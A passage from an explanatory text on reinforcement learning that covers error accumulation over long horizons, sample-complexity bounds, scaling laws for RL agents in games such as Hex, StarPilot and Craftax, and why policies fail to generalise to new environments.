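None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. In many cases success levelled off far below 100%. Enlarging the network of one method, SAC+BC, by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not come close to solving them all. Other changes, such as a different network design or training five times as long, helped little overall, although several improved results in the maze.

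The same methods generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because adding cubes also adds states and combinations to learn. Changing the algorithm while keeping the task fixed gives better evidence. When Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with 25- or 50-step targets and the same network size, its success rate rose substantially on many of the tasks.

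A long horizon may also make the policy hard to learn. Even with perfect value estimates, the best next movement can depend in a complicated way on a goal on the other side of a maze. A hierarchical policy divides this into the easier problems of choosing an intermediate goal and choosing movements that lead to it. On the eight-cube task, methods without this division had little or no success.

SHARSA, the method that the researchers propose, shortens both chains:

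1. One network, trained to imitate the recordings, proposes 32 intermediate goals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead.
2. A value network, trained with n-step targets, scores the proposals, and the algorithm keeps the best one.
3. Another imitation network chooses the movements towards that goal.

Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks. They did not master them all, and in some cases more data made the results worse. Errors still add up from one intermediate goal to the next, though there are fewer of them. The method also assumes that the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches.

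### The cost of longer targets

When recordings contain mistakes, an n-step target counts those mistakes against the state where the sequence began, even if the trained policy would not make them. Xu and colleagues describe the trade-off with an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of a chain of H steps:

error² ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²Ā².

L is the average squared gap between the estimates and their targets, and Ā is the average amount by which the recorded actions are worse than the policy's own. The formula treats the small errors as random and nearly unrelated to each other. Longer targets reduce the first term and increase the second.

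With H = 4,000 and L = 0.01, one-step targets give an error of about 6.3, as before. With n = 50, the error falls to 0.9 if the recorded actions are perfect, but rises to 39 if they lose just 0.01 of reward per step on average.

The HQL algorithm decides at each step whether to extend the target. It samples several alternative actions from a model that imitates the recordings and compares their estimated values with that of the recorded action. If the recorded action is at least as good as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses the estimate.

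They tested HQL on locks like those of Park and colleagues, with 512 to 4,096 states, but replaced up to 2.2% of the recorded presses with wrong ones. With clean recordings, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold from the shortest lock to the longest, while 64-step learning and HQL avoided this growth. With any wrong presses in the data, 64-step learning failed, and HQL had a lower error than both other methods at every length.

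Accumulation alone can't easily explain the thousandfold growth. If the error per step stayed the same, a lock eight times as long would have about three times the total error if the errors were random, and eight times if they all had the same sign. Some of the growth may be due to unfinished learning, because one-step updates carry information back only one state at a time.

On six groups of simulated robot tasks with horizons of 500 to 4,000 steps, HQL had an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best method with ordinary TD targets. These agents had also practised in the simulator after learning from the recordings. In the giant humanoid maze, HQL reached only 28%. On eight tasks of up to 5,000 steps, a version that treats 25 movements as one decision reached 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. This comparison used only one training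 run per method and task.

On the robot tasks, 77% of HQL's targets extended only one step, and none extended more than six. The average was about 1.3 steps, which would shorten a chain of 4,000 estimates to about 3,000. By the formula above, that reduces the accumulated error by only about an eighth. HQL clearly works better than fixed-length targets in these tests, but the shorter chain probably isn't the main reason.

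### Mistakes while acting

An agent with a good policy can still fail at a long task because each step is another chance to make an error. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and any failure ends the task, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the 3,000 steps of the five-minute delivery, it is about 5%. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps, the agent would need to succeed at each step with probability of about 0.99999.

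This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them. Suppose instead that the robot still makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, but corrects some share of its mistakes before they do damage. The chance of completing the task is then as follows.

| Share of mistakes corrected | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
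| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Correcting 90% of mistakes lets the robot go ten times as far with the same chance of success. The chance of success still falls exponentially with distance, but it can fall slowly enough not to matter for a given task.

How far a mistake sets the agent back also depends on the environment. In a corridor 1,000 tiles long, a robot that moves the wrong way on one step in a thousand needs about 1,002 steps on average, because each mistake adds only two steps. With the same error rate on the lock where a wrong press sends the agent back to the start, the average is about 1,720 presses. At a length of 10,000, the corridor takes about 10,020 steps and the lock about 22 million presses. The required number of correct actions and the reliability per action are the same in both environments, so they aren't enough to predict this difference.

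The assumption that mistakes are independent can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A robot trained only on successful trips may act poorly after it drifts into a side room, so one mistake makes the next more likely. But a good policy can avoid situations in which mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a robot that cannot recover from a skid can still slow down on wet floors.

Longer tasks can also arguably be easier, because they leave more room for correction. If the robot opens a stiff door on 60% of attempts, it has about a 99% chance of opening it within five attempts. A hiring manager who often misjudges candidates can still build a good team over several years by replacing people who turn out badly. A language model that works through a mathematics problem step by step writes a much longer answer than one that states the result immediately, but it is often more accurate,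 partly because it can break the problem up and notice mistakes.

This is a good objection to treating length as difficulty, but the 37% calculation uses the number of steps that must go right, not the number the agent is allowed. An agent with more time than it needs can use the extra time to repair mistakes, but only if it notices them and they can still be undone, unlike dropping the parcel down the lift shaft.

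Some long tasks are also just many short ones in a row. If a robot starts each delivery afresh, a shift of a thousand deliveries gives it little more to learn than a single one. Part of the difficulty of long tasks comes from exploration, and recorded demonstrations can remove that part. Few experiments vary the length of a task and keep everything else fixed, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from length itself.

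### Bounds that barely depend on the horizon

*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives theorists a stronger reason to doubt that long horizons make learning hard. It presents an algorithm for the case where the total reward in an episode is never more than 1. The number of episodes the algorithm needs depends on powers of the number of states, the number of actions and the accuracy required, but only on powers of log H, where H is the episode length. This disproved a 2018 conjecture by Jiang and Agarwal that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to some power of H even in this case.

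This is possible because a longer episode also provides more data. In a corridor of twenty tiles, an episode of 10,000 steps visits the same tiles repeatedly, and the agent learns a little about their effects each time. The algorithm works from a finite list of policies guaranteed to contain a nearly optimal one. To evaluate a policy, it pieces together simulated episodes from transitions recorded while following other policies. It runs the policy in the real environment only if the recorded transitions would run out too often. The list gets longer as H grows, but the number of episodes needed depends only on the logarithm of the list's length.

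That algorithm takes exponential time to run. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient one. With S states, A actions and a permitted shortfall of ε from the best possible return, it needs about

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the corridor with two actions and ε = 0.1, this comes to 4,000 + 8,000 = 12,000, whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. When ε is small enough, the first term dominates, and it matches the minimum for problems with a horizon of one step, again up to logarithms.

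Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithm of H, but their bound grows like (SA) to a power proportional to S. For the corridor, that could be roughly 40²⁰, or about 10³², so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

These theorems can be reconciled with the experiments on locks and robots by looking at what the theorems measure and assume. They count episodes rather than steps, so the number of steps still grows in proportion to H. They also measure the shortfall as a fraction of the largest possible total reward. With ε = 0.1, a robot that can make a thousand deliveries in a long episode may miss a hundred of them, whereas in an episode with ten deliveries it may miss only one. Finally, they assume the environment works the same way at every step. Zhang and colleagues note that if its rules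 can change from one step to the next, an extra factor of √H in the regret is unavoidable.

Most importantly, the number of states, S, stays the same as H grows. On the locks of Park and colleagues, however, every extra press adds a state, so S equals the length of the lock. The first term of the bound then grows in proportion to the length and the second in proportion to its square. Longer real-world tasks often have more states too, because they involve more places to go and more things to remember.

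The theorems apply to algorithms that keep a separate record for every state and action, which is impossible for a humanoid in a maze. They show that a long horizon need not make learning much harder when there are few states, and that the accumulation of errors in deep TD learning is partly caused by the method. Park and colleagues cite these results as a reason to think the problem is solvable, but nobody has yet shown how to get the same guarantee with neural networks.

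## How training cost grows with the environment

An engineer who has trained a robot in an office building may want to estimate what training it for the city will cost. Worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for this, and the experiments on locks and mazes are better at explaining why the cost grows than at predicting how fast. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates performance to resources such as network size, number of interactions or total compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). If a law fitted to cheap runs also holds for expensive ones, the engineer can use it to estimate the cost in advance. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying a resource by ten always multiplies the result by the same factor.

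### Measuring performance by its cost

Mean return is a poor quantity to fit. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter from Procgen, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. Hilton and colleagues note that reaching an average of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 doesn't take much more. The way the game awards points makes the learning curve uneven, so there is no reason to expect a simple formula to fit it.

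"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" replaces the return with intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to reach the same return with any network size in a model family. Suppose a small network reaches a return of 15 after 10 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a medium one after 4 × 10¹⁴ and a large one after 7 × 10¹⁴. Any agent with a return of 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, however it was trained.

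On the most efficient runs, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so that relationship isn't a discovery. The finding is that the other runs follow a power law too. With N parameters and E interactions, intrinsic performance I is approximately given by

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E).

The first term on the right is the shortfall from too small a network, and the second is the shortfall from too little experience. The researchers fit the coefficients N_c and E_c and the exponents α_N and α_E. The definition of I then determines β.

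Compute is roughly proportional to N × E, so under a fixed compute budget C, a larger network must train on less experience. Minimising the right-hand side for a given C shows that the best network size grows as C to the power 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). For the hard mode of StarPilot this exponent is 0.54, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.5 times as large and train on about 2.9 times as many interactions.

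### Differences between games

Hilton and colleagues fitted the law to the MNIST digit task, to easy and hard modes of three Procgen games, and to a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2. The exponent for the best network size was between 0.40 and 0.65 in Procgen, between 0.66 and 0.80 for MNIST, and about 0.76 for Dota 2. The coefficients varied far more. Dota 2 and MNIST with the shortest horizon have similar exponents, but a network of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to be an efficient use of compute.

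This means that on Dota 2 a network of a given size is worth training for much longer before a larger one becomes a better use of compute, not that Dota 2 takes 2,000 times as much compute to master. The researchers suggest that Dota 2 has a longer horizon in a general sense, which fits their experiment where the digit task needed more compute as an artificial horizon grew. But the two tasks also differ in almost every other way, including the type of network used.

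Procgen games have an easy and a hard mode, which allow a closer comparison. The mode had no clear effect on the exponents, but hard mode took more compute, at least in CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes in CoinRun falls as a power of compute. By the fitted constants, reaching three failures per ten successes takes about 30 times as much compute in hard mode as in easy mode, and reaching one failure per ten takes about 50 times as much.

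Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the precise values of their constants. They took snapshots from one long run per network instead of tuning a separate run for each budget. Some of their networks trained too briefly, the exponents drifted during training, and for Dota 2 they had only one run per network size. They think the exponent for network size might be about 0.5 everywhere if measured carefully enough, but they doubt that these problems can explain differences of several orders of magnitude in the coefficients.

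A complex environment may also take more compute to simulate. If one step of the simulator takes as much compute as running a network of N_e parameters, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e)E. Training a network with far fewer than N_e parameters is then rarely efficient, because a larger one would need fewer steps to learn.

### Comparison with human players

The same law allows a rough comparison with people. When StarPilot is slowed to three frames a second, a person can average about 20 points after a few episodes. Hilton and colleagues extrapolate that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to reach that score, about 10,000 times as many as the person. For Dota 2, they guess that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match such a network after five billion interactions, which would make the person 100 to 1,000 times as efficient.

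So the gap was smaller in Dota 2, the more complex game. One likely reason is that a StarPilot agent has to learn to interpret images, while the Dota 2 agent receives structured information about the game. People bring a lifetime of experience to both games, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink for networks with useful pretraining.

### The same game on a larger board

The cleanest evidence comes from the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and uses a network to guide a search through possible moves.

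Jones measured strength in Elo points, the system used in chess. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Perfect play has a rating of 0. Between the level of random play and perfect play, the best rating on a board of side b with compute C is approximately

Elo = 510 log₁₀C − 430b − 4,400.

Ten times the compute adds about 510 rating points on any board. Adding one row and one column to the board lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute. Setting the rating to 0 gives the approximate compute needed for perfect play.

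| Board | Ways to fill the cells (empty, black or white) | Compute for perfect play (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 2 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 5×5 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 7×7 | 2 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | 4 × 10³⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

From the smallest board to the largest, the training compute grows by a factor of about 100,000, while the number of board arrangements, some of which cannot occur in a game, grows by a factor of about 10³⁴. Compute grows exponentially with the side length of the board, but much more slowly than the number of arrangements.

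Jones also found that laws fitted to small boards predicted performance on larger ones, and that the error shrank quickly with each board added to the fit. He found no sudden jump in difficulty at any board size.

The factor of 7 is less certain than the smoothness of the trend. When Jones rated the agents only by their games against one top player, the fitted constants implied a factor of nearly 10. He also writes that the compute needed to improve on random play at all grows fourfold with each step up in board size, although the main fit implies only about twofold. A larger board has more states, more actions and longer games, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

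The number of possible moves seems to matter less than one might expect for how much extra compute improves play. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, which offers at most 7 moves per turn, and Pentago, which offers up to 288. In both games, ten times the compute added about 220 Elo points. Pentago games are shorter, averaging 17 moves against 25, which may partly offset the effect of having more moves to choose from. Jones found a gain more than twice as large in Hex, which Neumann and Gros can't explain. The difference could be due to the game, or to Jones making his networks deeper as well as wider.

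### Predicting runs a hundred times larger

Most of these laws describe already completed runs. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) focused more on testing predictions. They used A2C, a simple actor-critic method, to train agents on StarPilot and Craftax. Craftax is a game of exploration, fighting and survival whose levels change from one episode to the next.

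1. They searched for the best batch sizes and learning rates at budgets of up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and fitted power laws to these settings.
2. Using those settings, they trained networks of many sizes at each of several budgets, with ten runs per size, and fitted laws for the best size and the best performance.
3. They tested the laws at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, again with many sizes, and then trained a single size at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

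StarPilot and Craftax are single-player games, so the researchers created artificial matches between pairs of agents. Every agent played the same 1,024 reserved instances of the game, and the agent with the higher return on an instance won that match. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, with random play at 0. Mean return extrapolated poorly in StarPilot and did not fit even the smaller runs in Craftax, but Elo rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

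| Game | Compute relative to the largest fitted runs | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error in expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 points |
| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 points |

These are good predictions for reinforcement learning, but both of the largest runs fell about 80 points short, reaching ratings the laws predict for a little under half the compute. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 120 points for networks sized according to the law, instead of the predicted 224. The shortfall could be due to noise or a poor choice of network size at the largest budget, but it could also be the start of a slowdown.

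The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it trained on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues chose to save compute rather than data, so the result shows that a simple algorithm can get much further in a complex game if each frame takes little compute, but not that the agent learns more from each frame.

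### When a larger network does worse

The best network size normally only grows with the compute budget, but one part of the Craftax results did not follow this trend. A larger network performed better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this comes from a detail of the game. On most levels, the agent has to defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level, the door is always open, but it is surrounded by stone and hard to reach. The agents learned to fight first. Then they learned to reach the door and largely stopped fighting, although fighting still earned reward. Under this explanation, replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, and a smaller network sees more frames at the same budget. The agents' record of achievements fits this explanation.

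They compare it to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes as a cause of long plateaus in learning. It occurs only when improving one skill makes another worse and the agent, because its own behaviour generates its data, learns little about skills it is bad at.

Suppose the delivery robot has to turn left with red parcels and right with blue ones, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct turn. It can see the colour, but its network also has a shared preference for left or right. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of a correct turn for red and blue, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). With a policy-gradient method, these probabilities change at the rates

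dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab and dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab.

If the robot starts at J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, it gets better with red parcels and worse with blue ones, as J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 and J₂ falls at a rate of 0.006. If it reaches J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, its total performance improves more than 600 times more slowly than at J₁ = J₂ = 0.5. It has almost nothing left to learn about red parcels, and it almost never turns the right way with a blue one, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from.

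The plateau disappears if someone tells the robot the right answer after each attempt, as in supervised learning, if the robot explores at random, or if it uses a separate network for each colour. In versions with eight interfering skills, Schaul and colleagues found that agents typically learned a few and then picked up the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. An environment that requires many conflicting skills could therefore take far longer to learn than the same skills would separately. But Schaul and colleagues stress that many complex environments show no such plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill often helps with another.

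Board games are another exception to smooth scaling. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in Checkers and Oware, playing strength rose with network size and then fell. In these games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The larger networks judged these positions better but got worse at the early ones, which matter more. In Connect Four, the most common positions are early ones, and the networks judged these best even though they are the hardest to solve by search. How well the networks judged a position seems to have depended more on how often it occurred than on how complex it was.

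Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not apply to all environments, because scaling depends on how the rewards fit with the way the environment works. They also tested only one algorithm, and others might not swap skills in the same way.

### More expensive or out of reach

Results from Hex, CoinRun and Craftax support the view that a harder environment often just needs more training, and that small experiments can show how quickly the amount grows. Similarly, for Q-learning and related methods, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that small runs predict the data and compute that larger ones need. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, study how to divide a budget between a larger network and more updates per interaction. For language models, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that extrapolating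 to up to about twice the compute is reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

However, researchers can fit such laws only where agents already make progress. Hilton and colleagues chose their three Procgen games partly because their learning curves were less noisy than those of other games. Every game of Hex has a winner, so even two random players produce a useful signal. On the combination lock with a single reward, nearly every run below the necessary budget scores zero, so there is no curve to extrapolate. Intrinsic performance isn't defined for a return that no network has reached.

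More compute may also fail to help. An agent that has to guess a hidden context does no better however long it trains. Offline methods levelled off on long robot tasks, but shorter chains of estimates brought further progress, so the limit there came from the methods rather than the tasks.

Training can become infeasible even when the compute it needs grows at a predictable rate. Jones trained an agent to nearly perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board in about three hours on one graphics card. If the compute needed grows sevenfold each time the board gets one cell wider, a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times as much, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the boards he tested.

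Training a robot may be limited by time rather than compute. One robot making ten decisions a second would need about 430 years to gather the 135 billion frames of the Craftax run, so that much experience could come only from a simulator or from a great many robots.

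## Why mastery of the training environments does not carry over

A delivery robot trained until it delivers every parcel in 200 simulated office buildings may still fail in the 201st. This generalisation gap can have several causes. The training buildings may have left out too many combinations of conditions. The robot may be unsure how the new building works, and training may not have taught it how to act when it is unsure. Or a policy that works in every building may exist but be too hard to find.

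### Counting combinations

Suppose buildings differ in k independent factors, such as floor grip, parcel weight and lighting, and each factor has ten possible values. There are 10ᵏ combinations. With k = 2 there are 100, and 200 buildings drawn at random cover about 87% of them. With k = 6 there are a million, and 200 buildings cover at most 0.02%.

This count is misleading if the robot can handle each factor separately. Among 200 random buildings, each level of floor grip and each parcel weight appears about 20 times. If a slippery floor always means braking earlier and dim light always means switching on a lamp, the robot has already seen everything it needs. But a heavy parcel and a steep ramp might each be harmless alone but tip the robot over together. The important number is therefore how many factors jointly determine the right action.

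| Factors that jointly determine the right action | Combinations of their values | Share that 200 random buildings include |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot arm can combine factors it has seen separately. The arm learned by imitating human demonstrations. When the demonstrations covered individual values of these factors but not all their combinations, the arm succeeded in 59 of 90 tests of new combinations. With the same number of demonstrations from an unchanging scene, it succeeded in 22.

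However, the better result also depended on a large existing dataset of other robot tasks. Without it, the arm succeeded in only 28 tests. In entirely new environments, its success rate was 77.5% with both the varied demonstrations and the older data, 27.5% without the older data, and 2.5% without the variation. So a neural network can sometimes avoid the exponential count, but varied demonstrations alone were not enough here. The robot also learned by imitation, so it didn't have to discover the right actions itself.

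### Uncertainty about the new environment

More training buildings reduce the robot's uncertainty about a new one but rarely remove it, so how the robot acts while uncertain also matters. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme, et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map at the entrance or look through the enclosure windows, and using the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. In training, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so it stops using the windows. If it then misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would have done better to keep using the windows.

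The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing about the zoo is hidden in the usual sense. What the robot lacks is the correct rule for reading maps it has never seen. Ghosh and colleagues model this with what they call an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. They construct it as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution over all the environments that the agent might face. In the zoo example, each possible environment M has its own rule for how maps correspond to locations.
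2. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule on D, everything the agent observed in training. The environments that remain likely agree about the training zoos but may disagree about new ones.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the updated distribution and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
4. Let the agent see the ordinary state, but not which environment was drawn.

The expected return of a policy in this POMDP is

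J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D).

This equals the policy's expected return at test time if the original distribution was right. The best policy for new conditions is therefore the solution to a POMDP, even if every possible environment is an ordinary MDP. Such a policy generally needs memory, because the episode so far is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Suppose the robot reads the floor plan of a new building and estimates a 60% chance that the customer is behind door A and a 40% chance that the customer is behind door B. It can try again after a mistake, but each failed attempt lowers its reward by 1, and the episode ends after 20 attempts.

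| Rule | Chance of success | Average number of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 60% | 8 |
| Choose A at random on 55% of attempts | Nearly 100% | 0.98 |
| Alternate, starting with A | 100% | 0.4 |

The random rule is the best one for a robot without memory. It chooses each door in proportion to the square root of that door's probability, so with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot chooses the doors about 55% and 45% of the time.

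Ordinary training produces the rule that always chooses A. Once the robot has learned which door is right in each training building, its first attempt succeeds, so training gives it no incentive to learn what to do after a failure. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and standard algorithms search for one.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent had up to 20 guesses to find which of ten labels fit a picture. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures with every possible guess for each, so it didn't have to explore. On new pictures, DQN either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong label. An agent that eliminated wrong labels one by one did better, and so did one that guessed at random after its first mistake. All three performed equally well on the training pictures.

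An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem because it gets only one guess. If the robot had only one attempt, A would succeed 60% of the time, B 40%, and any mixture of the two somewhere in between. The robot should then pick A, and it wouldn't need to know how likely A was to succeed. A classifier scored on accuracy still makes mistakes on new images, but choosing the most likely label is the best it can do with the information it has. With several attempts, the less likely answers matter too.

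Ghosh and colleagues also prove that ignoring the uncertainty can make an agent perform arbitrarily badly, but the proofs rely on extreme cases. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 199 per step in the other 1%, while doing nothing gives 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of the environments, but it loses 1 per step on average, twice as much as choosing between the two at random. Most buildings probably don't combine such large losses with such rare exceptions.

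Adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution. Suppose the customer is at either the far left or the far right of a building with ten successive forks. The best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the first fork and keeps to it, so it succeeds on half of its trips. If it takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, it succeeds on only 19%.

### Training for uncertainty

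For a video game, the exact epistemic POMDP is too complicated to construct. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP, which trains four policies together:

1. For each policy, it draws levels at random from the training levels, with repeats allowed, so the four sets overlap but differ.
2. It trains each policy on its own set with PPO, and adds a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy.
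3. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, and then scales these probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two policies, and one chooses door A with probability 0.9 while the other chooses door B with probability 0.8. The combined policy chooses A about 53% of the time. If both choose A with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. The combined policy therefore acts more randomly when the training levels don't determine which action is best.

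With 200 training levels for each game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three Procgen games, Maze, Dodgeball and Heist (a maze with locked doors), and about the same in a fourth, BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this. Training several policies without the penalty helped less, so the gain did not come only from using an ensemble.

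This is moderately good evidence that uncertainty matters, but LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so it can't work by elimination. Ensembles can also help for other reasons. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) copied a trained agent's policy into several new networks and averaged them. When the data used for copying was varied enough, the average could do significantly better than the original agent in new environments. Their theory explains this by symmetry. For instance, a robot arm that trains at four angles around a target should make the same relative movements at the angles in between, and averaging helps the networks do so. In that case the ensemble helps by getting closer to the right answer, rather than by acting better under uncertainty.

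There is also some evidence that deterministic policies get stuck in new levels. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested the same PPO policies with actions sampled from their probabilities and with the most probable action always chosen. On new levels of the game Miner, sampling scored 5.93, while always choosing the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of completely random play. Repeating a failing path would explain the low score, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, always choosing the most probable action worked better than sampling. The policies had trained for only 8 million steps, so some of their randomness may reflect unfinished learning.

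Keshari's results also make PPO look like a weak baseline in Heist. It scored 2.88 on new levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million steps improved PPO's score only on the training levels. LEEP's gain in Heist is still real, but Ghosh and colleagues trained for longer and with different settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Keshari's.

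Another approach is to hide information from the people who demonstrate the task. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to play Maze and Heist while seeing only the area around their character, so that they had to explore. Policies that imitated these players did better on new levels than policies that imitated players who could see the whole maze. Imitating people with a restricted view also worked better for a real robot that had to insert pegs into holes of different shapes. All the policies saw the full image and could use earlier observations.

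One term in the bound on error in new tasks is proportional to √(I/m), where I is how much information the demonstrator has about the specific task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. Blindfolding the demonstrator, which lowers I, improves the bound only if the demonstrator can still do the task well without the missing information. The experiments suggest that exploratory behaviour carries over better than going straight to a known goal, but they used imitation, so they don't show that reinforcement learning would discover such behaviour.

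### Similar environments with a policy that is hard to find

Even if one policy is optimal in every environment, it may be infeasible to find. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, study families of environments with the same states and actions, and a total reward of at most 1. Such a family satisfies Weak Proximity if

- the reward for the same action in the same state differs by at most ξᵣ between any two environments;
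- the probabilities of the next states differ by at most ξₜ (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event);
- a single deterministic policy π* comes within α of the best possible return in every environment, starting from the start state s₀.

Writing V_M(π, s) for the return of policy π from state s in environment M, the last condition is

V_M(π*, s₀) ≥ max_π V_M(π, s₀) − α for every M.

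Strong Proximity requires the same inequality from every state s, not just s₀.

Training in one environment is enough if the differences between environments are tiny. Over H steps, a policy's returns in two environments differ by at most H(ξᵣ + ξₜ). When H = 100 and both differences are 0.0001, this bound is 0.02. But if the rewards differ by about 1/H, the bound is about 1, which is the entire range of possible returns, so a high return in one environment doesn't guarantee a high return in the other.

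For differences of that size, Malik and colleagues prove that Weak Proximity is not enough. They construct families in which ξᵣ is proportional to 1/H, the transitions are identical and α = 0. Any algorithm needs

Ω(min{|A|ᴴ, 2ᵈ})

queries to have at least an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. Here Ω means "at least a constant times", |A| is the number of actions, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample environments for free, query any state directly, and solve any single environment in a polynomial number of queries.

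The proof uses a building with a fork at every step. One hidden route earns the full reward in every environment. By the halfway point, the forks have split the building into about 2^(H/2) wings. Every wing without the hidden route contains a decoy route that also earns the full reward, but the decoys are in different places in different environments. In any one environment, an agent can enter a wing, search its first few forks until it finds a reward, and follow the rewards to the end. Nothing on the way to the wings indicates which one contains the hidden route, so the agent will almost certainly find a decoy, which is useless in nearly all the other environments.

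The argument seems to justify a smaller exponent than the theorem claims. Within one environment, the decoys are at the same position in every wing, so after finding one, an agent could check that position in the other wings until it finds the one where the decoy is missing. For two actions and H = 100, that takes about 10¹⁵ queries instead of 10³⁰, which is still exponential and far too many.

A smaller example shows why it isn't enough for a policy to be good from the start state. Suppose the robot can go right into a room with one door, which always leads to the customer, or left into a room with two doors, A and B. Door A leads to the customer in half of the buildings, and door B does in the other half. The robot has one attempt and can't tell the buildings apart.

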